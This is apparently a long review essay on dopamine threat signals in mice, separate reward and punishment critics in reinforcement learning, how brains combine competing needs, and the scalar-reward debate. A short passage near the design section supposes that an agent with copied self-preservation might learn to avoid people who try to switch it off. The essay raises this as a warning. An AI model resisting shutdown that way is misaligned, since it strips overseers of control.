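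Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024), from another laboratory, also report an aversive prediction error in these cells while animals learn that a cue predicts danger.

### How mice get past the monster

If the threat signal doesn't dip when nothing bad happens, something else has to reduce its effect on behaviour. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues looked for it by having the harmless "monster" charge at thirsty mice on their way to water.

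On the first trial with a moving monster, all 24 mice crossed the line that made it charge. As the session went on, they increasingly turned back before the line because they had learned to predict the charge from the sight of the monster. A motionless monster did little to deter mice that had never seen it move, but mice that had met a moving one the day before gave up on most trials.

In later sessions the mice succeeded more often, but after crossing the line they still returned home faster than they did without a monster. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice had overcome the threat but still predicted it. This is plausible, although a mouse that expects no harm might also hurry away from a loud charging object.

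The group then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine input to the tail in six mice and compared them with six controls. The treated mice got the water from the first trial with the monster. Without a monster the two groups did equally well, so the treatment hadn't just made the mice keener on water. The treated mice also ran home as fast as the controls after setting the monster off, so they had evidently noticed it. In another test, a drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer made mice more likely to give up, even with a small monster that most untreated mice got past. If only the water were counted, losing the threat signal would look like an improvement, and in this arena it was one because the monster was harmless.

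Dopamine acts on two main types of output cell in the striatum, called D1 and D2 cells after the receptors they carry. Their roles in the tail turned out to be opposed:

- Mice without D1 cells in the tail (six, against six controls) avoided the monster less from the first day.
- Mice without D2 cells there (twelve, against twelve controls) avoided it about as much as controls on the first day, but didn't improve over the following days.

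Recordings from intact mice fit this. D1 activity rose sharply when the monster charged, and rose further on trials when the mouse gave up. D2 activity climbed from when the door opened until the mouse reached the water, was higher on successful trials, and increased over the sessions.

So mice seem to get past the monster because a second process develops that opposes the first, not simply because they forget the threat. As a rough illustration, avoidance might be 6 − 1 = 5 on the first day and 6 − 5 = 1 a week later, with the threat estimate unchanged at 6. If the opposing process then failed, the caution would return at once, without relearning. It is less certain that the D1 cells preserve the estimate, because their activity drifted downwards over the sessions, though not significantly, and the dopamine response to the charge clearly shrank.

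### Threat and reward signals overlap

Later experiments cast doubt on the clean split between a reward channel and a threat channel that the results so far suggest. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) destroyed the dopamine cells that project to the ventral striatum, the supposed reward side, and tested the mice in the same kind of task. The mice became worse at making long trips for water, as expected, but they also became worse at avoiding the monster, much as mice do when they lose dopamine in the tail of the striatum.

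The reason may be that the shelter is a goal too, since ventral dopamine tracked progress towards home as well as towards water. If so, an escaping animal is partly pursuing safety, using the same brain mechanisms it uses to pursue water. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a review of avoidance research, supports this. It reports that dopamine in the reward regions increases when avoidance turns out better than expected, as it does for an unexpectedly good reward.

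The ventral striatum also receives information about threats in other ways. *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* reports that dopamine in the ventral striatum fell during bursts of noise, and fell further when the noise was louder, although Menegas and colleagues had seen little response to tones there. The review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* reports that dopamine in the lowest part of this region rises for both unpleasant events and rewards. The brain seems to have a general value signal that includes information about some threats, plus a specialised threat signal.

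The specialised signal also affects learning about reward. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* summarises an experiment in which Tsuruga and colleagues (2026) gave mice three odours, one followed by water, one by a puff of air and one by nothing. The mice first learned to blink at the odour that predicted the puff. As they got used to the puff, they blinked less and started to lick in anticipation of the water. The dopamine response to the puff in the tail was strong at first and faded over the same period.

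The researchers then used light to keep the threat signal from fading. The mice were slower to get used to the puff and also worse at learning to seek the water. If the two channels were independent, prolonging the threat signal should not have affected learning about water. *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, an earlier version of the study, describes the effect on reward learning as indirect. A mouse that is still defending itself may pay less attention to the water.

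*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) proposes that the brain needs no separate threat objective. In this theory, dopamine serves a single value, which is reward minus a penalty for departing from default behavior. In simulations, this accounts for both the threat errors and the action errors in the tail of the striatum. Testing this computational proposal will require experiments designed to distinguish it from the two-channel account.

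### A fear system with an adjustable weight

Even if the brain's channels overlap, a separate fear system might be useful in a machine. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one and measured its benefits and drawbacks.

Their agent has two parts. The ordinary part learns Q(s, a), the return to expect from action a in situation s, with rewards and punishments combined in the usual way. The fear part sees only punishment. It takes the reward R, discards anything positive, and learns how much punishment to expect in each situation:

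p = −min(R, 0)

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α(p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s))

The predicted punishment then adds to the appeal of withdrawing, and a weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much it counts:

Appeal of withdrawing = (1 − ω)Q(s, withdraw) + ωV_p(s)

Appeal of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes tries others. Suppose a mouse expects 10 from the water and −6 from the fright if it goes on, and nothing if it turns back. Then Q is 4 for going on and 0 for turning back, and V_p is 6. With ω at 0.1, going on scores 3.6 and turning back scores 0.6. With ω at 0.5, the scores are 2 and 3, so the mouse usually turns back, and at 0.9 they are 0.4 and 5.4. The two scores are equal at ω = 0.4. The fright counts twice, once in Q and once through V_p.

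In the flexible version, ω depends on how surprised the agent has been lately. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors, whatever their sign:

Ω ← Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here η is a small learning rate and κ converts surprise into a weight. If κ is 0.1, an average error of 5 gives ω = 0.5 and the mouse tends to turn back. Once its predictions improve and the average error falls to 2, ω is 0.2 and the mouse goes on.

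Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to find a goal worth 1 while avoiding squares that cost 0.1 each. One move in ten went astray. They averaged ten runs of 1,000 episodes:

| Fear weight ω | Pain during learning | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | Less than with no fear system | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Least of the three fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
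| Fixed at 0.9 | High | Very many |
| Flexible | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

The most fearful agent was not the safest, because it kept withdrawing instead of heading for the goal. Episodes ended only at the goal, so it kept wandering and getting hurt. The flexible agent started cautiously and relaxed as it learned, ending with a weight on fear of about 0.42. The weight never fell to zero because there was always a chance that a move would go in the wrong direction.

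This is a real gain, but the comparison gave the flexible agent an advantage. Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment and claim only that some settings ease the trade-off. A fixed weight tuned as carefully might have narrowed the gap. The agent had also learned its withdrawal responses beforehand, in the same grid with only punishments. Mahajan and colleagues suppose that evolution supplies these responses in animals, but a robot's designer would have to supply them somehow.

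A second environment, a T-shaped maze, shows a drawback of the separate fear signal. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1. The right arm led to a reward of 1 but passed through squares with penalties totaling at least 0.5, so after discounting it was only slightly better. An agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. As ω rose, agents increasingly settled for the small reward and learned less about the route to the large one. Mahajan and colleagues present this as a benefit because no reward can cancel the record of punishment, which keeps losses low. That is a benefit only if the designer thinks a loss of 0.5 matters more than its value in the reward function.

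The group also tested the model on 28 people in virtual reality. Each person met jellyfish of four colours over 240 trials and either touched the jellyfish or pulled back. The wrong choice usually brought an electric shock. For two of the colours, the right choice prevented the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the person did in the first half of the trials, and after that the right choice mattered for these colours too. People received about 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

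The direct measures of behaviour, such as how often people wrongly pulled back, gave no statistically significant result. The support comes from models fitted to the choices and reaction times. A flexible fear weight fitted better than a fixed one, although adding a simple preference for touching had improved the fit more. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, so a model in which fear simply fades with time might fit about as well. Because people could gain nothing except the absence of a shock, the experiment doesn't test how they trade threat against reward.

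Mahajan and colleagues concede that an ordinary learner that simply weighted punishments more heavily might behave much like one with a separate fear system. Their case for a separate system in people rests partly on the brain's known fear circuits, which an engineer has no reason to reproduce for their own sake.

### Learning the worst that could happen

MaxPain, an earlier algorithm, separates punishment from reward in a way that can't be reproduced by giving punishment more weight. Standard Q-learning values each action as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step. Suppose an agent walks near a cliff, and stepping off carries a penalty of 10. Q-learning assigns no penalty to moving right up to the edge, because the agent can still turn back from there. That is correct for an agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best, but an agent that is still learning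 also tries other actions and might step off.

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, therefore had the agent learn two values for each action. One assumes the best later choices about reward, and the other assumes the worst later choices about pain:

Q₊(s, a) moves towards reward + γ × (highest Q₊ in s′)

Q₋(s, a) moves towards pain + γ × (highest Q₋ in s′)

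With γ at 0.9, moving to the edge of the cliff now has a pain value of 9. The agent favours actions with a high Q₊ and a low Q₋.

If two critics evaluate the same policy, their values can be added together to give those of a single critic. This isn't true of MaxPain, because one of its critics learns values for an agent that seeks reward and the other for an agent that seeks pain. Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley.

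Later versions replaced the tables of values with neural networks. Deep MaxPain turns each set of values into its own policy and mixes the two. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reports that Deep MaxPain guided a small wheeled robot through mazes using a laser scanner and camera images, and that learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later.

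Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, softened the worst-case rule. If the two actions available next would bring pains of 0 and 10, the worst case is 10 and the average is 5, and their rule can give any value in between. In small test environments, predictions of punishment spread back to earlier situations only when the rule was weighted towards the worst case.

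The better an agent avoids pain, the less it gathers of the experience it needs to learn its pain values. To address this, Wang and Uchibe sorted the agent's memories into two stores, according to whether the pain-seeking or the goal-seeking policy was more likely to have produced each action, and trained each set of values on its own store. This improved navigation in a simulated maze.

Assuming the worst has a cost that resembles an illness. Zorowitz and colleagues, whose work Mahajan and Seymour review, modelled anxiety with a learner that mixes best-case and worst-case predictions:

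V(s) = (1 − β) × (best action's value) + β × (worst action's value)

Suppose a corridor ends in a danger of 10 and has a safe exit at every step. With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the predicted threat is 1 at one step from the danger and about 0.008 at three steps. With β at 0.9, it is 9 at one step and still 5.9 at three. The learner with the higher β gives little weight to its own ability to leave in time, so it predicts a large threat even where escape is easy. MaxPain's pain values correspond to β = 1. The right β for an agent depends on how reliable its later choices are, which changes as it learns.

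### What a designer might copy

Mahajan and Seymour interpret the fear system as a controller that enforces a soft constraint on accumulated pain, but they note that some harms, such as severe injury, may be better treated as fixed bounds. The distinction seems right, and it limits how far animals can serve as a model for AI constraints. In most of the experiments above, the mouse's caution eventually gave way. The review also cites work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger and thirst suppressed lasting pain, so an animal's need for reward can weaken the cost signal itself. This makes sense for an animal that would otherwise starve, but an engineer who wants a limit to hold even when breaking it would bring reward should avoid such a mechanism.

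Some features do look worth copying. A separate record of harm that reward can't cancel lets designers inspect and adjust the agent's caution without retraining everything else. A high initial estimate of danger and slow learning from apparently safe outcomes suit any case where the agent may not recover from its first mistake. The grid-world agent of Mahajan and colleagues lacks the high initial estimate. Its average surprise starts at zero, so its fear has no weight until something surprises it.

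A designer also has to make sure that what an agent has learned about harm affects its actions. Illescas-Huerta, Hernández-Ortiz and Sotres-Bayon (2026), in *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict*, trained rats to cross a grid for food and to expect a shock when they heard a noise. The experimenters then silenced the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region, in eight rats. These rats approached the food during the noise almost as if there were no noise, while nine controls froze and hesitated. Rats with the same region silenced still froze normally to a warning tone in a separate test, so the memory of danger was intact. Similarly, an AI agent could have a critic that predicts harm accurately and still do the harm if the prediction doesn't affect its choice of action.

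The flexible weight is harder to recommend because it falls as the agent's predictions improve, even when the agent is correctly predicting harm. An agent certain that a profitable action would hurt someone would have no prediction error, so its fear would lose its weight when the case for restraint was clearest. The harm would then count only as much as it does in the ordinary reward. A designer could keep the extra caution under uncertainty but set a minimum weight.

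Avoidance can also keep a mistaken fear from being corrected. The 2025 review of avoidance research describes how relief rewards each escape, so a person may keep avoiding something long after the danger has passed. People with chronic pain who avoid moving may never discover that movement has stopped hurting. An AI agent that had wrongly learned to treat a harmless action as dangerous would have the same problem. Unlike an animal, though, it has designers who can examine its estimate of the danger, test the action in a simulation and correct the mistake directly.

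The largest difference is that an animal's threat response protects the animal itself, while most constraints on AI systems protect other people. The analogy is close for a robot that must not fall down the stairs, which has roughly the mouse's problem. But an agent doesn't feel harm to someone else as an animal feels its own injuries. It registers that harm only if a designer has found a way to measure it, and the measure may be a poor proxy. This makes experience a less reliable guide for the agent. If the monster charges fifty times and never hurts the mouse, the mouse has good evidence that the monster is harmless. An agent that breaks a privacy rule fifty times without a penalty has weaker evidence that breaking it is harmless, because possibly nobody was checking.

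Copying an animal's goal of self-preservation along with its threat system could make an agent less safe. Mahajan and Seymour hope this research will lead to self-preserving machines, which makes sense for a robot that has to survive rough ground. But an agent whose threat signal responded to every interruption might also learn to avoid people who try to switch it off.

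## How the brain combines its signals into one action

A mouse in a doorway can't run to the water and hide in the shelter at the same time. Its brain may learn from several signals, but they have to produce one movement, so the brain must reconcile them. It could do this when it computes reward, when it estimates value or when it chooses an action.

Suppose the water is worth 10 and the fright is worth -6. The brain could add the two as they happen and learn only the total, 4. It could also learn a value for each and add them when the mouse has to choose. Or it could keep them separate, and a system for drinking would compete with a system for hiding for control of the legs. In all three cases, this mouse goes for the water.

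Suppose the mouse then drinks at home until water is worth half as much to it. If it stored only the total, it still values going out at 4 and keeps doing so until experience corrects that value. If it stored the values separately, it computes 5 − 6 = −1 and stays in. If the two systems compete, the mouse hides, because the value of hiding is 6 and the value of drinking is only 5.

### Combining needs in the reward

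Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine the animal's needs before any learning takes place. Their theory starts from set points, the ideal levels of water, temperature, blood sugar and so on. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points at once, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

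D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

Here d₁ is the distance from the first set point, d₂ is the distance from the second, and n and m are constants. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, the formula reproduces several familiar facts about animals. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal, and a strong need reduces the appeal of rewards that don't satisfy it.

Take n = 4 and m = 2, and a mouse that is 4 units short of water. Each drink supplies one unit:

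| Drink | Water shortage | Reward if not hungry | Reward if also 4 units short of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 3 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3 → 2 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 → 1 too much | −1 | −0.03 |

In this example, the fifth drink is already a punishment, whereas a fixed reward of 7 per drink would make the hundredth as attractive as the first. The hungry mouse turns to food well before the fifth drink, because after one drink a unit of food is worth 5.6 and another drink only 1.9.

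The mouse also can't gain reward overall by making itself thirsty and then drinking. Going from 0 to 4 units short gives a reward of −16, and drinking its way back gives +16. If the recovery comes later and counts for only 0.9 as much, the round trip adds up to −1.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as later rewards count for less, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points. Without this discounting, the total would depend only on where the body started and ended, even if it passed through dangerous states in between.

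One weakness of the theory, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy it, is that the brain has to estimate water's effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth, because water takes time to reach the blood. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. They stopped seeking water after the same total intake whichever way it arrived, so the reward came from sensations in the mouth, while satiation depended on how much water the body received.

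This makes the reward a proxy that can be wrong, as it is with saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate how much need it will relieve. Saccharin contains no calories, so consuming it does not reduce the shortage, and satiation would not end the pursuit. Diminishing returns limit an agent only if what it senses as reward also changes the level that the reward depends on.

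Simulated agents can learn to balance needs from a reward of this kind. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged agent to walk around an enclosure and collect red and blue food, which supplied two imaginary nutrients. The reward was the reduction in squared distance from the target levels of both nutrients, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. Agents with different simulated metabolisms reproduced the compromises real animals make when their food contains too much of one nutrient and too little of another. The agent could sense its own nutrient levels but learned from one number per step, so balancing several needs doesn't by itself require several rewards.

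### Combining needs in the values

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, keep the needs apart for longer. Their model learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and each value has its own prediction error, like the separate water and threat critics described earlier. The model adds the values up only when it has to judge a situation:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + … = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

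Here Vᵢ is the value learned for reward i, and the weight mᵢ is the animal's current need for that reward. The weight can be negative when the body already has too much of it. As with those critics, keeping the values separate makes no difference as long as the weights stay the same.

The main example is an experiment on rats. One lever appeared before a dose of sugar solution in the rat's mouth, and another before a dose of extremely salty water, which the rats found very unpleasant. The experimenters then injected drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition these rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

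Suppose the salt lever predicts 10 units of salt, the sugar lever predicts 5 units of sugar, and the weights are normally −0.5 for salt and 1 for sugar. The salt lever is worth −5 and the sugar lever is worth 5. If the injection raises the weight on salt to 1, the salt lever becomes worth 10, although no prediction has changed. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would have stored only the −5 and would avoid the salt lever until it had received the salt again.

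A rat that could plan would also pass this test, by remembering that the lever brings salt and working out that it now needs salt. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also plan this way. They argue for a simpler mechanism because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst.

Dopamine responses can change just as quickly. In another experiment that Millidge and colleagues model, rats had eaten their fill of one of two rewards. On the first trial, before the rats had received that reward again, dopamine rose less for the lever that delivered it. To fit such data, they multiply each prediction error by a weight for the present need, so the speed of learning changes with the square of the weight. This agrees with evidence that animals learn less about food when they are full. However, it also means that the rat learns about salt at a quarter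 of full speed when the weight is −0.5, and would learn nothing at a weight of zero. In this version of the model, the rats could revalue salt at once only because they had disliked it rather than been indifferent to it.

The model also requires the types of reward it tracks to be specified in advance. A rat that had kept no record of salt could not have changed the weight on it. Because the model adds the needs up, it can't represent hunger making water less attractive, whereas the homeostatic formula can.

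#### Nineteen neurons

If each need has its own error, some dopamine cells should respond more to one type of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this. In it, Lak and colleagues recorded from 19 dopamine cells while showing a monkey five pictures. Three of the pictures predicted different amounts of juice, and the other two predicted different amounts of banana.

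All 19 cells responded more to pictures that predicted a more valuable reward. In seven of them, the effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. About one of the 19 would pass the statistical test by chance, and the count never reached seven when the researchers shuffled the reward types 1,000 times. The monkey liked the largest juice and the largest banana best. If the cells all carried a single error signal, those that responded strongly to one of these rewards should have responded strongly to the other, but the correlation was close to zero.

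Most cells responded to a mixture of the two errors. This doesn't rule out the model, because a simulated network with mixed errors and random connections still learned the right values.

But 19 cells from one monkey are very weak evidence. The experimenters didn't vary hunger and thirst separately, so the recordings don't test the adjustable weights, which are central to the model. The recordings may not even show that there are separate errors. In the feature-specific model, which has only one reward error, a cell that received mainly juice-related features would also favour juice. It would help to make an animal hungry but not thirsty and see whether the food-preferring cells change first.

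### Competing for the body

Both of these theories add the needs together. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) proposes a competition instead. In this proposal, the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum, act as a central switch. Systems for feeding, drinking and escape each send a signal whose strength reflects both the body's need and what is in view, and the system with the strongest signal takes control.

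One argument for a central switch is that it needs fewer connections. If ten systems each had to inhibit all the others directly, they would need 90 connections, and an eleventh system would add 20 more. With a central switch, ten systems need 20 connections and an eleventh adds two.

*Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues, 2023) reviews how the brain might switch between actions. The output cells of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the areas that produce movement. When one action is selected, the inhibition is lifted for that movement only. If a predator appears while an animal is eating, a faster route through the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, briefly strengthens the inhibition everywhere. The animal stops eating, and another action can be selected.

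Signals for approach and escape may travel by different routes. In rats and mice, one area of the midbrain triggers escape from things overhead, which are likely to be predators, and another triggers approach to things below, which are more likely to be food or young. Coizet and colleagues trace partly separate pathways from these two areas towards the striatum. The evidence is mainly anatomical, so it shows that the connections exist but not that the brain uses them to choose between approach and escape.

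An animal may choose differently if its brain's systems compete for control than if the brain adds their values together. Suppose one place offers water worth 8, and another offers water worth 6 and food worth 6. A brain that adds the values chooses the second place, which is worth 12. If the systems compete and the drinking system wins, the animal goes to the first place because the water there is worth more, and the value of the food doesn't affect the choice.

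Competition can also cause what Redgrave and colleagues call dithering. An animal slightly hungrier than thirsty takes one bite, becomes slightly thirstier than hungry, leaves for the water, takes one sip and turns back. The remedy is to strengthen whichever bid is winning, so the animal finishes one activity before it switches.

Competition still requires a shared scale. Redgrave and colleagues say the switch can compare bids only if they come in "some common currency". A robot can avoid this requirement by giving some behaviours fixed priority over others. Redgrave and colleagues consider fixed priorities too rigid for adult vertebrates, and these become hard to set as the number of behaviours grows.

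### When a habit and a plan disagree

Two controllers can favor different actions even when both are driven by the same reward, because they predict it differently. A habit system stores one number for each action. A planner computes, step by step, what an action will lead to and what that outcome is worth now.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making the reward less desirable. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat its fill of that food or pair the food with illness. They then give the rat the lever again, but no food. After moderate training, rats press much less. After long training, they press almost as much as before, unless the task involves two actions and two different foods, in which case they still respond to the food's loss of value.

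*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this pattern with a simple arbitration rule. Each system estimates the value of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the brain uses the more certain one. Suppose the habit system still values pressing the lever at 8, while the planner takes the spoiled food into account and computes 0. The rat stops pressing if the planner's estimate is more certain and keeps pressing if the habit system's is.

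The planner uses limited experience more efficiently, so its estimates are more certain early in training. But each step of planning adds some error, while looking up a stored number adds almost none. In a simple task, the habit system's estimates therefore eventually become more certain than the planner's. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more possibilities, and the planner's estimates remain more certain. The simulations reproduced this pattern, although the theory was designed to explain results that were already known.

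Calculating uncertainty exactly could use up the effort that a habit saves. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed a method that needs less computation and tested it on people. In their model, the brain estimates how reliable the habit system is from its recent errors in predicting reward, and how reliable the planner is from its recent errors in predicting the next situation. Activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the lower side of the frontal lobe, tracked both estimates.

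In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) found related signals in a harder task. Twenty-four people made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens whose value in money changed on every trial. The first choice led to one of two situations, with odds of either 90/10 or 50/50, and the second offered either two or four options. People planned more when there were more options, but fell back on habit when the outcomes were also unpredictable. So the brain seems to weigh the difficulty of planning as well as its reliability.

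Brain imaging can't show that this region arbitrates between planning and habit. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) interfered with a nearby region on the right side, and people relied more on habit. But interfering with planning itself would have the same effect as interfering with arbitration, so the result doesn't show which of the two was disrupted.

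The brain can use reliability to choose which forecast to trust, but not to decide whether water matters more than safety. Daw and colleagues stress that their two controllers have the same goals, and both controllers express value as a single number. This arbitration therefore differs from the flexible fear weight of the previous section, where uncertainty changes how much an objective counts. An arbiter may not always be necessary, since in the model of Greenstreet and colleagues, control passed from the reward-taught system to the action-taught system without one.

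### The dispute over a common currency

Many neuroscientists think the brain converts everything into one scale of value. Much of the evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that some cells in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex track the value of one of the juices on offer, others track which juice the monkey chooses, and others track the value of the chosen juice. A circuit for comparing values would need these signals as its inputs and outputs. In people, overlapping regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. One of these regions tracks the rate at which a person will trade money for a look at a face, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, although that paper doubts that the brain uses a single scale.

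Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain mostly chooses without using common-currency values. They define such a value strictly, as a single number for an item's worth that is comparable across all kinds of goods and doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

Many of the recordings don't meet that definition. In an early study, cells responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one, although the same pattern could arise if cells with a limited range of firing rates adjusted to the range of rewards on offer. Most experiments used only three or four rewards, so cells that signaled only which reward was present could also appear to rank them.

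They propose a sharper test. If cells encode value, two pictures that each predict 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one picture that predicts 0.2 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this. I think even a positive result would not settle the question, because a cell that signalled the volume of juice rather than its value would also pass. Combining juice with food would be more convincing.

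Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex haven't settled whether its value signals cause choices. Electrical stimulation there can bias choices, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* takes this as proof that they do. But inactivating the medial part of the region had no effect on choices in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, and Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things they have already experienced. These two findings don't rule out a value scale in the brain, because *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other regions with value signals, and one of those might be enough.

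#### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose that need no common scale. For example, someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. Such rules reproduce many of the inconsistencies in human choice, including cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which could not happen if they gave each option a single number and chose the highest.

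An animal could also learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor trained by prediction errors may end up with preferences of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but its preferences don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good.

People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In one experiment, they learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. This might also happen if the brain valued each option relative to the other in its pair, but not if it valued all four on one fixed scale.

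This is good evidence against a fixed value for every good. But in the standard model, learning still depends on a single number, because the errors that train such an actor come from a critic that has already added all the rewards together. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that summing future rewards requires rewards that can be added.

Whether the brain does without a scalar therefore depends on which of these accounts is right, and on whether the question is about learning or choice:

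| How the brain reconciles its signals | Where a single number appears | What it keeps separate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the reduction of one overall drive | In the reward, before learning | The sensed level of each need |
| It weights separate values by present need | When it judges an option | A value and an error for each need |
| Systems compete and the strongest wins | In the strength of each bid | Each system's aims and predictions |
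| It learns preferences without action values | In the error that trains them | Nothing, unless the errors are also separate |
| It compares one attribute at a time, or uses fixed priorities | Nowhere | Every attribute or objective |

Only the last of these does not use the number at all. The evidence for it comes mostly from how people and animals choose between options, and reveals little about how the brain learned what it likes. The salt experiment supports the more modest claim that an animal can change the weights on its needs without relearning what its actions lead to.

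## What a single reward number can and cannot express

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. If so, the brain's separate teaching signals would matter less to AI designers. For example, a squirrel that only wants to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them. The paper's best real example is AlphaZero, a program rewarded only at the end of each game. It learned the openings, tactics and endgames of Go without a separate objective for any of them.

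In "Reward is enough", David Silver and his colleagues distinguish their claim from Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Their claim could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false, because they expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. They suggest that a reward of 1 for each round pebble might lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and found a pebble-collecting company. But a designer who wants a particular behaviour from the agent also needs a reward that expresses it.

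In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that animals have many objectives, that a scalar can't represent some trade-offs, and that maximising a scalar is more dangerous. These arguments are independent and differ in strength.

The biological argument is that evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and relief from pain. Even if the brain values these on a common scale, the weight it gives each need changes with context. The experiments on thirst and salt described earlier support this, but they don't rule out a scalar reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which rejects the reward hypothesis on other grounds, accepts that a designer can treat changing weights as part of the state. The same drink then brings different rewards to a thirsty mouse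 and a sated one because they are in different states.

Vamplew and colleagues compare the danger of the pebble collector to that of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The danger is real, but it comes from maximising a reward that leaves out most of what people care about, so rewarding the agent for both pebbles and paperclips would not remove it. Their better point is that designers may find it easier to list several concerns than to combine them into one number, and easier to see afterwards which one the agent neglected. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

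The claim about trade-offs is mathematical, so it has a more definite answer.

### Trade-offs and utility functions

A multi-objective decision process has the same states, actions and discount factor as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but the reward at each step is a vector. The return is then also a vector, with one discounted sum for each objective (*It's a matter of timescale*, 2026).

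One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. There are usually many Pareto-optimal policies, and choosing among them requires a utility function, u, which turns each vector into one number.

Suppose a drone delivers food to two remote households. It can spend the day supplying the first, for a return of (10, 0), or the second, for (0, 10). If it visits both, it loses time travelling between them, and the return is (4, 4). None of these policies dominates another.

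Maximizing a weighted sum never selects (4, 4). With weight w on the first household and 1 − w on the second, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, and the better of the first two always scores at least 5.

But the drone could also toss a coin each morning to decide which household to supply. Each household would then get 5 on average, and (5, 5) dominates (4, 4). Whether (4, 4) is ever the best choice depends on whether the utility function applies to the average return or to the return from each day. Suppose the designer cares about the worse-off household, so that u is the smaller of the two numbers:

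| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average of each day's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first household | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second household | 0 | 0 |
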